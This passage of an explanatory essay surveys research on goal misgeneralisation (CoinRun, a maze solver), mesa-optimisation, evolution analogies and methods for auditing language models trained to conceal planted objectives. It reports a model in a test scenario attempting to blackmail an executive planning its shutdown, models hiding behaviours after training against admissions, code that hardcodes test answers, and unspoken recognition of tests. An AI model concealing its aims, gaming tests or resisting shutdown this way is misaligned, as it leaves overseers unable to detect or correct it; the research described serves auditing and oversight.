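loss = error in the butterfly + 0.1 × error in the redrawn neuron pictures.

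Symmetric, simple pictures are easier to compress, so gradient descent now favours them. To stop the second network from adapting to messy pictures, the program trains it only on the quarter of each picture that it already redraws best.

In successful runs, the neurons' pictures were clearly more regular and more often symmetric than after ordinary training. But the method did not always work, and the outcome could depend on the random starting weights. The new networks also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Still, these networks show that a readable drawing network does not require breeding, and that a training program can reward order directly.

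Sheppard and colleagues tested related versions of the method on a transformer that learns division modulo 97. With weight decay alone, the transformer typically took 98,000 steps to get at least 99% of new problems right. With the fastest version, which compressed its attention patterns, it took 8,000. This is evidence that regular internal patterns help a network to generalise, but faster learning does not show that people could explain the resulting network.

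### Does this extend to large models?

Nobody has bred a language model on a site like Picbreeder, so there is no orderly counterpart to compare with a gradient-trained one. Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on models that can use a skill in one setting but not in another. In three out of three attempts, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers. When asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 all three times. A single general procedure for adding should not depend on what the objects are, so the researchers infer that GPT-3 had several procedures.

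This is weak evidence, because a model could have a single procedure for adding and still misread the question about animals. GPT-4 got such questions right, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell why. Its separate procedures may have merged into one, or further training may have covered the missing cases while leaving the procedures separate. Outputs alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, since two networks can draw the same skull with different internal structures.

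Studies of trained models' internals have found both patchwork and order. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, which used many narrow rules about particular squares. They also cite research on Claude, which added 36 and 59 partly by a rule of thumb that about 40 plus about 50 is about 92. Sheppard and colleagues, by contrast, point out that language models represent colours, counting and the days of the week as regular shapes in their activations. They suggest that models may be orderly on topics with plenty of training data and fractured where data is scarce. They have not tested this, and their own method has only been tried on small networks.

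*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a reason why transformers might represent independent things separately. Suppose a model has to track three unrelated things, each of which can be in four states. There are 64 combinations, but if the model represents each thing separately, it needs only three probabilities per thing, since the fourth follows from the others, or nine numbers in total. It can store the three things in perpendicular directions of its activations, which need not line up with single neurons. Someone who examined the model one neuron at a time, as one can with the skull network, could therefore miss this structure.

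## A game agent that ran past the coin

The thermostat that switched at 20 degrees instead of 18 gave the right output for every training question, and its mistake mattered only when the room was at 19. When a network takes many actions in a row, this kind of mistake can look like the pursuit of a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a now-standard example from CoinRun, a simple video game.

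The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. Nothing else gives any reward, so anyone who reads the training program can see that the agent is supposed to get the coin.

### Training with the coin at the far end

The agent is a neural network that receives the pixels on the screen and chooses the next move. Langosco and colleagues trained it with PPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, rather than by selecting among random copies. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, which varied too much for a memorised sequence of moves to work. But in every level the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

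For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but earns little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing something else. This differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

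An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only ran and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small lead may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues compared their trained agent with one for which the coin is invisible. The trained agent missed the coin less often, so the coin may have had some influence.

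An agent that runs to the end of the level could be heading for the wall or simply moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The critic, the part that PPO trains to predict reward, gave its highest prediction just before the agent reached the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to the prediction. The critic had therefore learned to associate reward with the wall instead of the coin, while the part that chooses actions had learned to move right.

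### Equal scores for different goals

Suppose a single neuron controls whether the agent jumps to the right. One input is 1 if there is a coin ahead and 0 if there isn't, and the other is 1 if the end wall is ahead and 0 if it isn't. The coin input has weight a and the wall input has weight b, so the neuron's sum is z = a × coin + b × wall. The formula from the thermostat example, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into the probability of jumping.

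The table gives this probability for three pairs of weights.

| Weights | Coin and wall together | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| a = 0, b = 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

In the training levels the coin and the wall always appear together, so only the sum of a and b affects the score. If these three neurons were offspring in a genetic algorithm, only luck could make one score higher than the others. The scores would also give evolution strategies no basis for moving the parent towards one of them rather than another.

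Gradient descent has the same problem. Both inputs are equal in every training level, so the gradients for a and b are always equal. Each step adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference between them never changes. Selection among random changes would let the difference drift, like the sideways movement of the sine network, and separate runs could end up with different preferences.

A real network has far more than two weights, and some substitutes are easier to learn than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback than the intended goal. Running right, for example, doesn't require the agent to recognise a coin. The easiest substitute may depend on the training method. Their experiment didn't include an agent trained by selection, so it can't show whether such an agent would also run past the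 coin. The agent would still face the same ambiguity, which comes from the levels and the reward.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When 2% of the levels were like this, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. The example with two weights suggests why so few levels can have this effect. Levels where the coin appears alone raise a and leave b unchanged. The other 98% do not undo this, because the difference between the weights has no effect on the score there.

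*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports a similar result. When the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level. Other tasks need more varied training. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right of a maze, the agents relied on that location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region during training.

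Armstrong and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity after training. Their algorithm compared the training levels with 50 new ones, without using any rewards from the new levels, and produced two possible goals: the coin and the right end of the level. A person then provided a single bit of information by picking one of two pictures to choose the goal. After further training towards that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

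Training can also favour a substitute that doesn't match the reward perfectly. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was worth collecting every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

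### When does behaviour count as pursuing a goal?

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ through a game. One is that the agent is trying to maximise some reward R, and the other is that it is a device d that follows fixed rules without a goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d)

The sums run over all the rewards and devices under consideration. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation.

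They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led straight to the goal's old position were about eight million times as probable for an agent with a goal as for a device. For a walker that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random, the device was the better explanation by about 14 to 1. The researchers generated these paths by rule, not with trained networks, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings.

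The definition uses only behaviour, so even a clear result leaves open what inside the network produces it.

### Looking for the goal inside a maze solver

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the internal workings of one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, a network with 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. Nobody had deliberately built a goal into the network, so there was no known correct answer to check an explanation against.

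Mini and colleagues first studied the agent's behaviour in 5,239 mazes where the path to the cheese forks from the path to the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In others it went towards the corner, and in some it reached neither. A formula based on three distances correctly predicted 82.4% of the time whether the agent would get the cheese. It was less likely to do so when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the fork, or far from the fork in a straight line. An agent that planned the shortest route would ignore the straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls, but Mini and colleagues are less sure that this distance has an effect than that the number of steps does.

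Next, the researchers looked for activations that track the cheese. Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16, known as channels, which roughly preserve the layout of the maze. They looked at pictures of these grids with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's position.

The researchers tested whether the agent uses these channels by replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most probable move at the fork 11% of the time when the positions matched and 40% of the time when they differed. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, but they also carry other information. The difference was smaller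 for the average change in the probabilities of all moves across whole mazes, which was 0.88% when the positions matched and 1.26% when they differed.

They could also redirect the agent without any further training. Setting a single activation in one channel to 5.5 often made the agent ignore the real cheese and go to the corresponding place in the maze. That is one number out of 32,768. To measure the effect for every possible target, they removed the cheese and calculated

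P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

where pᵢ is the probability that the agent makes the correct move at step i of the shortest path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13, P averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a path of ten steps, a value of 0.695 means a chance of only about 2.6% of walking the whole path without a wrong move, so their control was partial. Targets far from the usual route to the corner were the hardest to reach. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits, so there must be other mechanisms for seeking cheese that the researchers had not found.

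In a further experiment, the researchers recorded the agent's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from its activations while it was running. The agent then often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more. They computed a similar difference for the top-right corner. Adding it made the agent seek the corner more, but subtracting it did not make the agent seek the corner less. When they subtracted the cheese difference and added the corner difference at the same time, both effects appeared.

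Mini and colleagues describe the agent as having several goals that depend on the context, because it goes to different places in different mazes, the layout helps to predict which, and the researchers could weaken one tendency while strengthening another. One could also describe it as having a single objective that weighs the cheese against the corner, since the formula that predicts its choices is a single weighted sum. But neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" alone fits its behaviour.

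This is about as close as anyone has come to finding a goal in the activations of such a network. But the researchers found a map of where the cheese is and evidence that the map affects the agent's moves. The channels do not contain a statement that cheese is worth having. It also helped that the researchers knew what to look for and that the grids look like the maze. A language model has no comparable picture of its surroundings.

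### Flattery in language models

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, see the same problem in language models. They discuss it in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Training has often rewarded models for flattering users. Two aims fit the training data equally well: helping people and getting them to say they were helped. Yudkowsky and Soares think models have learned the second, and cite cases in which models flattered users to the point of contributing to psychosis.

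Flattery differs from the CoinRun failure because it comes from a fault in the reward. In CoinRun, the researchers rewarded exactly what they wanted, and the agent earned little reward once the coin had moved. A flattering model can go on earning high ratings because the people who rate it like flattery, and a model that pursued only high ratings would flatter them too. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, an essay that replies to the book, likewise blames the training objective when models confirm users' delusions.

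As evidence on the other side, the essay notes that developers have trained models to respond carefully to people in distress, and that these models can often recognise an irrational belief and gently question it. The essay takes this as a sign that training can connect a concept related to human welfare to a model's behaviour. But it also mentions emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, often for the worse. Neither text reports an experiment like the one with the moved coin, in which researchers change one feature of the situation and see which of two goals the model follows. The examples show that language models can acquire tendencies nobody wanted, but they give little evidence about whether a stable goal causes those tendencies.

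### Does the network optimise anything?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, introduced the usual terms for this question. A training program is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. The network it produces may or may not be an optimiser too. An image classifier, for example, does well on its loss but generally doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimiser, and the training program that produced it the base optimiser.

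In a maze, a mesa-optimiser might rate several routes by some standard and follow the best. Another network might have many habits such as "at a fork, turn towards the top right". Both could reach the corner equally often.

Training scores only outputs, so a network that searches well by an objective it has learned can get a high score as long as that objective and the reward agree during training. A guarantee about the training objective may therefore not hold for the learned one. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the two match "inner alignment".

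Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network plans towards an objective of its own, although the CoinRun agent is sometimes cited as an example. Moving right requires no search, and goals can misgeneralise without it. Mini and colleagues also did not show that the maze solver compares routes. Both experiments support the distinction between the training objective and what the network pursues, but not the stronger claim of mesa-optimisation.

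### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alex Turner, who supervised the work on the maze solver, argues in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that people misunderstand what reward does. In the simplest policy gradient method, the training program changes the weights after an action by

α × reward × gradient of log(probability of that action).

Here the reward is just a multiplier. A large reward makes the action much more probable in similar situations, whatever computation in the network led to it. That computation may have depended on the coin, the wall or the direction of travel. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent the reward, let alone to have it as a goal. Turner concludes that agents trained in this way will not come to value reward for its own sake as their main aim.

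He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would rather have the reward than the pizza. The CoinRun agent fails the first condition, since it runs past the coin, which is the only thing in the level that carries a reward.

In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO, which train a network to act without a model of what its actions will lead to. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, the writer Gwern disagrees with him and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. For example, a program can plan ahead by predicting the reward for each possible move and use those predictions to choose its actions.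 Others point to language models that cheat on their tests, but this evidence fits both views. A model may cheat because it wants the reward, or because cheating happened to earn rewards in training and became a habit.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states, which an agent tries to bring about, from success metrics, which measure how well it did. In CoinRun, the reward was the success metric, while the right end of the level was closer to a target state. According to the essay, the two can diverge once training has ended, because the system still acts but no longer learns from its results.

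A network also need not have a single unified objective. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Turner said that maximising an objective seemed an improper way to think about the properties people want from advanced AI. He was discussing how to design systems, but the experiments raise the same doubt about how to describe them. The actor and the critic in CoinRun followed different substitutes for the coin, and the maze solver's destination depended on the maze. More capable systems might become more consistent, but neither experiment tested that.

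### The comparison with natural selection

Selection among random changes resembles natural selection, and many arguments about the aims of AI systems start from what evolution produced. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to people, who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares make a longer argument from this comparison.

1. Natural selection favours whatever behaviour helps animals to reproduce, whether or not they understand why it helps. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters.
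2. Planning to pass on one's genes would require a brain that understands winter, food and reproduction. An instinct to hide nuts is much easier for evolution to find, and squirrels needed food long before they could have had such a brain.
3. Evolution therefore produced many drives towards things that used to go along with reproduction. Humans, for instance, like sugar and did not evolve a direct desire for good nutrition.
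4. Once people had the intelligence and technology to make new foods, the tastiest ones were no longer good for them.
5. Gradient descent likewise strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the score, so it will also produce drives that nobody intended.
6. A very capable AI would have new options, as people did, and would use them to pursue aims that no longer match what its developers wanted.

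CoinRun and the game with the keys are small examples of the first five steps, but the last step goes well beyond them. The agent that ran past the coin did no harm, and a few extra levels corrected it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that any way of growing a superintelligence would run into such complications, but the examples of the squirrels and the sugar do not show how far an AI's aims would stray or whether developers could correct them in time.

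*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* also acknowledges that gradient descent differs greatly from evolution. Evolution gains only a few bits of information per generation and has to store everything it learns in a genome of about 750 megabytes, which directs the growth of a whole brain. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly. The paper argues that this makes friendly AI less likely. A simple way for a small genome to make people seem trustworthy was to make some of them actually honest, but a network with billions of weights has room for many patterns of behaviour and doesn't need that shortcut.

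### Replies to the comparison

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that AI training lacks the two levels that human evolution had. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities could suddenly expand while the methods that kept it safe stop working, much as human abilities outgrew what evolution had prepared for.

Pope attributes the sudden rise of humans to the removal of one bottleneck, the loss of knowledge between generations. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. In most animals, nearly all of this learning is lost at death, and only the genes are passed on. Human culture preserved some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genes.

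According to Pope, to repeat what happened in evolution, an AI developer would have to build one learning system inside another, give the inner system an objective that does not mention human values, let it do billions of times as much optimisation as the outer one, and leave it unsupervised. No sensible developer would do this, and it would waste computing power. Developers put most of their computation into training one large network directly. Pope therefore holds that evolution is no evidence that AI abilities will jump suddenly or that an AI's aims will fail to match human values.

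*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that explaining one episode in human history is no reason to stop using evolution as evidence for anything, because by that standard people would have to give up most arguments from similar cases. Pope's claim is narrower than that, since it applies only where the known cause is absent from AI. But CoinRun is a problem for the part of his argument about aims. Gradient descent adjusted the agent's weights directly, with no inner learner doing billions of times as much optimisation, and the agent still learned to move right and ignore the coin. Pope's account of culture gives good reason to doubt that evolution predicts sudden jumps, but unintended aims can arise without two levels of optimisation.

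Other critics dispute what evolution selected for. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that evolution selects particular traits, and fitness only measures how strongly selection favours them. If the comparison with AI training holds, AIs should mostly do what they were selected to do. On this view, the CoinRun agent did what training had selected, which was to run to the end of the level. That removes the puzzle about evolution, but the agent still ran past the coin it was meant to collect.

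*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* instead accepts fitness as the measure and points out that human intelligence has hugely increased it. The essay argues that if intelligence usually led a species to abandon reproduction, there should be traces of earlier intelligent species that died out this way. However, humans are the only known species with advanced technology, and effective contraception is recent, so the size of the human population so far is weak evidence about the long run.

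*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes dog breeding as a better comparison than natural selection, which has no plan. Breeders choose both the animals' surroundings and the traits they want, just as developers choose the training data and the rewards. Dogs have become much friendlier to people than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack unprovoked. According to the essay, gradient descent should work better still, because it calculates the change to each weight instead of relying on lucky mutations, and because language models can represent complicated human concepts that a dog's genes cannot.

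Choosing the rewards is an advantage over natural selection, but Langosco and colleagues had this advantage too, and their agent still ran past the coin even though the reward was correct. They corrected the agent with levels where the coin was not at the end. They could build those levels because they already suspected that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level. Developers of a language model would have to think of the possible confusions among a vast number of features that occurred together in training.

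## A language model with a planted hidden objective

Mini and colleagues could not check their account of the maze solver against a known goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues made such a check possible by training a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. Teams that did not know the objective then tried to find it, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded.

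### A model trained to please a faulty scorer

People cannot rate every answer a language model gives during reinforcement learning, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. Its predictions serve as the reward, but they are sometimes wrong. If the reward model overrates recipes that contain chocolate, for example, the language model can get more reward by adding chocolate, whatever the user asked for.

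Marks and colleagues built their model's objective around such faults. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of training. In the first, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on text that included invented documents about a nonexistent academic paper, supposedly by researchers at Oxford. The paper was said to list 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some are harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but one is a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. If the model also acts on the remaining five, it must be drawing on the invented documents, because the second stage did not reward it for acting on those.

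To solve the problem, an auditor has to find what connects the habits, not just list them. The connection is that the model has learned what reward models supposedly favour and writes its answers to match. A reader may notice chocolate in the banana bread recipe and a recommendation of bottled water in another answer, but neither answer mentions a reward model.

### Traces in the data and in conversation

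The most direct evidence is in the training data. Someone who can search the text for "reward model" will probably find the imaginary paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes with this model depended crucially on access to the data. When an objective arises unplanned, the training data may contain no such document. In CoinRun, for example, none of the levels contained a description of an agent that runs to the right.

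Asking the model about its objective does not work, because its training taught it to conceal the answer. That training applied to what the model writes as the assistant, but a chat model still works by continuing text, and a conversation is text in which the user and the assistant take turns. Marks and colleagues therefore ended the text with a marker that opens the user's turn, so that the model wrote the user's next message. They also had it continue ordinary text outside any conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that both methods can reveal things the model conceals as the assistant.

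### Splitting activations into features

The third place to look is inside the model, where the activations are hard to read partly because of superposition, as in the toy image network that recorded cats, cars and boats with two neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simple network that tries to undo this mixing. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than there are neurons, and describes each list of activations h as a sum of a few of them:

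h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction from the dictionary, which researchers call a feature. Each f is a number, zero or larger, that gives the strength of that feature. In its basic form, the autoencoder trains on the loss

loss = |h − reconstruction|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second puts a price on every feature in use, and λ sets the price.

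A photo of a car gives the toy network's neurons the activations −0.5 and 0.87. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions for a cat (1, 0), a car (−0.5, 0.87) and a boat (−0.5, −0.87). One car reproduces the activations exactly. Two cars, a cat and a boat also reproduce them exactly, because the directions for one car, one cat and one boat add up to zero. The first description adds λ to the loss and the second adds 4λ, so the loss is lower for "one car".

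However, this training doesn't label a feature "car". The features have only numbers, so a person or another language model has to look at the inputs that activate each feature most and guess a label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that performs well may fail when the data change. Auditors can test a label on new inputs, or strengthen the feature artificially and see whether the answers change as expected from the label.

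Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, used such features in automated audits of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. Their auditors could find the objective with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text did not include the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first autoencoder may have worked largely as a complicated way of searching the training data. It could also miss a concept that appears rarely in the data or that the model pieced together from many documents.

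### Automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can start afresh each time. The auditor that Bricken and colleagues built talks to the suspect model, searches its training data, looks at its features and tests its own hypotheses. Under realistic conditions, a single run found the planted objective 13% of the time. Many runs got stuck on an early idea, and pooling the findings of several parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. The features and the data search were key to the auditor's success. Bricken and colleagues had also used this game to develop the auditor, so it might do worse on other models.

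A single planted objective is a narrow basis for comparing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in separate copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. One behaviour is flattering every user, another is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They taught each behaviour to half of its copies through example conversations and to the other half through documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit its behaviour, which makes 56 models.

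The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The table gives the paper's reported success rates for all 56 models combined. In every row, the auditor could also chat with the model normally.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
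| A helper model writes many texts for the suspect model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the suspect model writes the user's turn | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many opening words for the suspect model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Answers after a change to the activations that is meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

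The three best tools use only the model's behaviour. Without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary chat, mainly because the auditor rarely used them well. Tools that use activations helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the milder kind of training against admitting it. With the stronger kind, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

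One of the planted behaviours is scepticism about laws that regulate AI. In the easier model trained on documents, the auditor found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But the auditor often failed to find a behaviour even with a good clue. Another model writes programs that contain the expected answers to the tests instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

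The test allows ten guesses, which makes it easier than naming the behaviour outright. The behaviours also came from narrow extra training, which Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge may make them easier to find than tendencies that develop gradually across a model's whole training.

Auditors do better when the model does not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditor work together to examine three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, along with two harmless models. The pair identified all three saboteurs and did not accuse either harmless model.

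### Training a model to describe activations

A feature's label is a short guess that somebody adds afterwards, but researchers have also trained language models to describe activations directly. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model, the oracle, to answer plain-English questions about the first model's activations. The researchers add those activations to the oracle's own at placeholders in the question. They trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers, using tasks such as determining from the activations whether a statement was true or which words came before or after a passage.

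The researchers tested the oracles on models with secrets that were not in the oracles' training. Some of these models hint at a secret word but never use it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On models that follow hidden instructions, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret, a method that uses only behaviour did better than the oracle.

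*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles still make things up and give vague answers. Oracles are also hard to test, because they can reconstruct the original text from the activations and work out an answer from that. In that case, a correct answer shows only what the first model had read. Bauer and colleagues changed the training in four ways, but this improved the oracles' abilities only slightly.

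### Descriptions that can be turned back into numbers

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and nobody has such answers for most of what goes on in a language model. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do without them. They consist of two language models, both based on the model under study. One receives a list of activations h and writes a description in English. The other sees only the description and tries to restore the activations. Their loss is

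loss = average of |h − restored h|².

A score of 0 means the second model does no better than always giving the average activations, and a score of 1 means it restores the activations perfectly. Initial training on ordinary summaries of texts brought the autoencoders' scores to between 0.3 and 0.4, and their final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss compares one set of numbers with another and does not require the description to be true. This is the main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, and the evidence supports it. For example, one autoencoder described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular source that was not in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred over several neighbouring words. But they could establish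 this only for claims about the text, which can be checked against the text itself, and not for claims about the model's plans or suspicions.

They also checked some descriptions by other means. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activations already mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme to match. An early version of the model also once answered an English question in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

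They then applied the method to the model with the planted objective. Even when the prompt was only a general question about hidden goals or a request for an omelette recipe, the descriptions came to mention the faults of reward models, and some named the imaginary Oxford study. Automated auditors did better with this tool than with the other tools tested, and they could succeed without the training data.

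The model that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the suspect model, so it has also learned about the imaginary study and could be mentioning it from its own weights instead of reading it in the activations. However, autoencoders for a later layer described specific habits but not reward models. If the copied weights alone were responsible, one would expect those autoencoders to mention reward models too.

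### Reading activations as single words

The Jacobian lens does not need a second language model. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It applies the idea behind the gradient to words instead of the loss. For each activation in a layer, the researchers calculate how nudging it up slightly would change the model's final activations, both at that point in the text and later on. They average the results over a thousand texts and collect them in a table J. The model's own last table of weights, W, then converts final activations into a score for every token. Apart from a rescaling step,

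token scores = W × J × h.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, with the values 2 and −1. If their average effects on the score for "reward" are 0.6 and 0.1, its score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If their effects on "water" are 0.1 and 0.5, its score is −0.3, so "reward" ranks higher. On average, these activations would make the model more likely to produce "reward" at some point, even if the word does not appear in the current answer.

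Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model with the planted objective as it began to answer. "Reward" and "bias" were regularly among the 25 highest-ranking words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" In a comparison model without the objective, neither word appeared for any question. The logit lens, an older method that uses W without J, found neither word in the model with the objective.

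This is a well-controlled result, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would see "reward" and "bias" among words such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot", with nothing to connect them, and could not tell from the lens whether the model was seeking rewards, avoiding bias or doing something else.

A separate experiment tested whether words found with the lens affect what a model does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an invented scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these words from the activations, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still declined in most runs, so its suspicion was only one of its reasons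 for declining.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens would catch every harmful plan. It can miss a concept with no single-word name, and a well-practised behaviour may not involve these words.

Sparse autoencoders, oracles, natural language autoencoders and the lens all read activations. J depends on the model's weights, but it describes nothing until the model runs on some input. None of these tools extracts a list of the model's objectives from the weights alone, so an auditor who never brings up recipes may not find out about the chocolate.

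### Reasoning text as a listing

Many language models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This text might seem to give the readable account of the computation that the weights lack. It also has some influence on the answer, because a model has a fixed number of layers for each token. A calculation too long for one pass has to continue through the text, which becomes part of the input for the next pass.

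However, training does not ensure that the text is complete or correct. Rewards often depend only on the final answer, so a mistake in the reasoning can go unpenalised, as one did in the Countdown example.

There is also evidence that models leave things out of the text they write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched their descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations for signs that it recognised tests as tests. They found such signs in more than 5% of the transcripts on ten of 16 tests, compared with 4% in a sample of ordinary programming sessions. On seven of these ten tests, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Nobody can check directly whether the model had recognised the tests, but the signs became less frequent or stayed the same when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

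Training can also make a model's text less informative without changing what the model does. The models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained often admitted their planted behaviours at first. After the training against admissions, they admitted the behaviours far less often but still showed them. Those admissions were answers to questions, but penalising incriminating reasoning could cause the same problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

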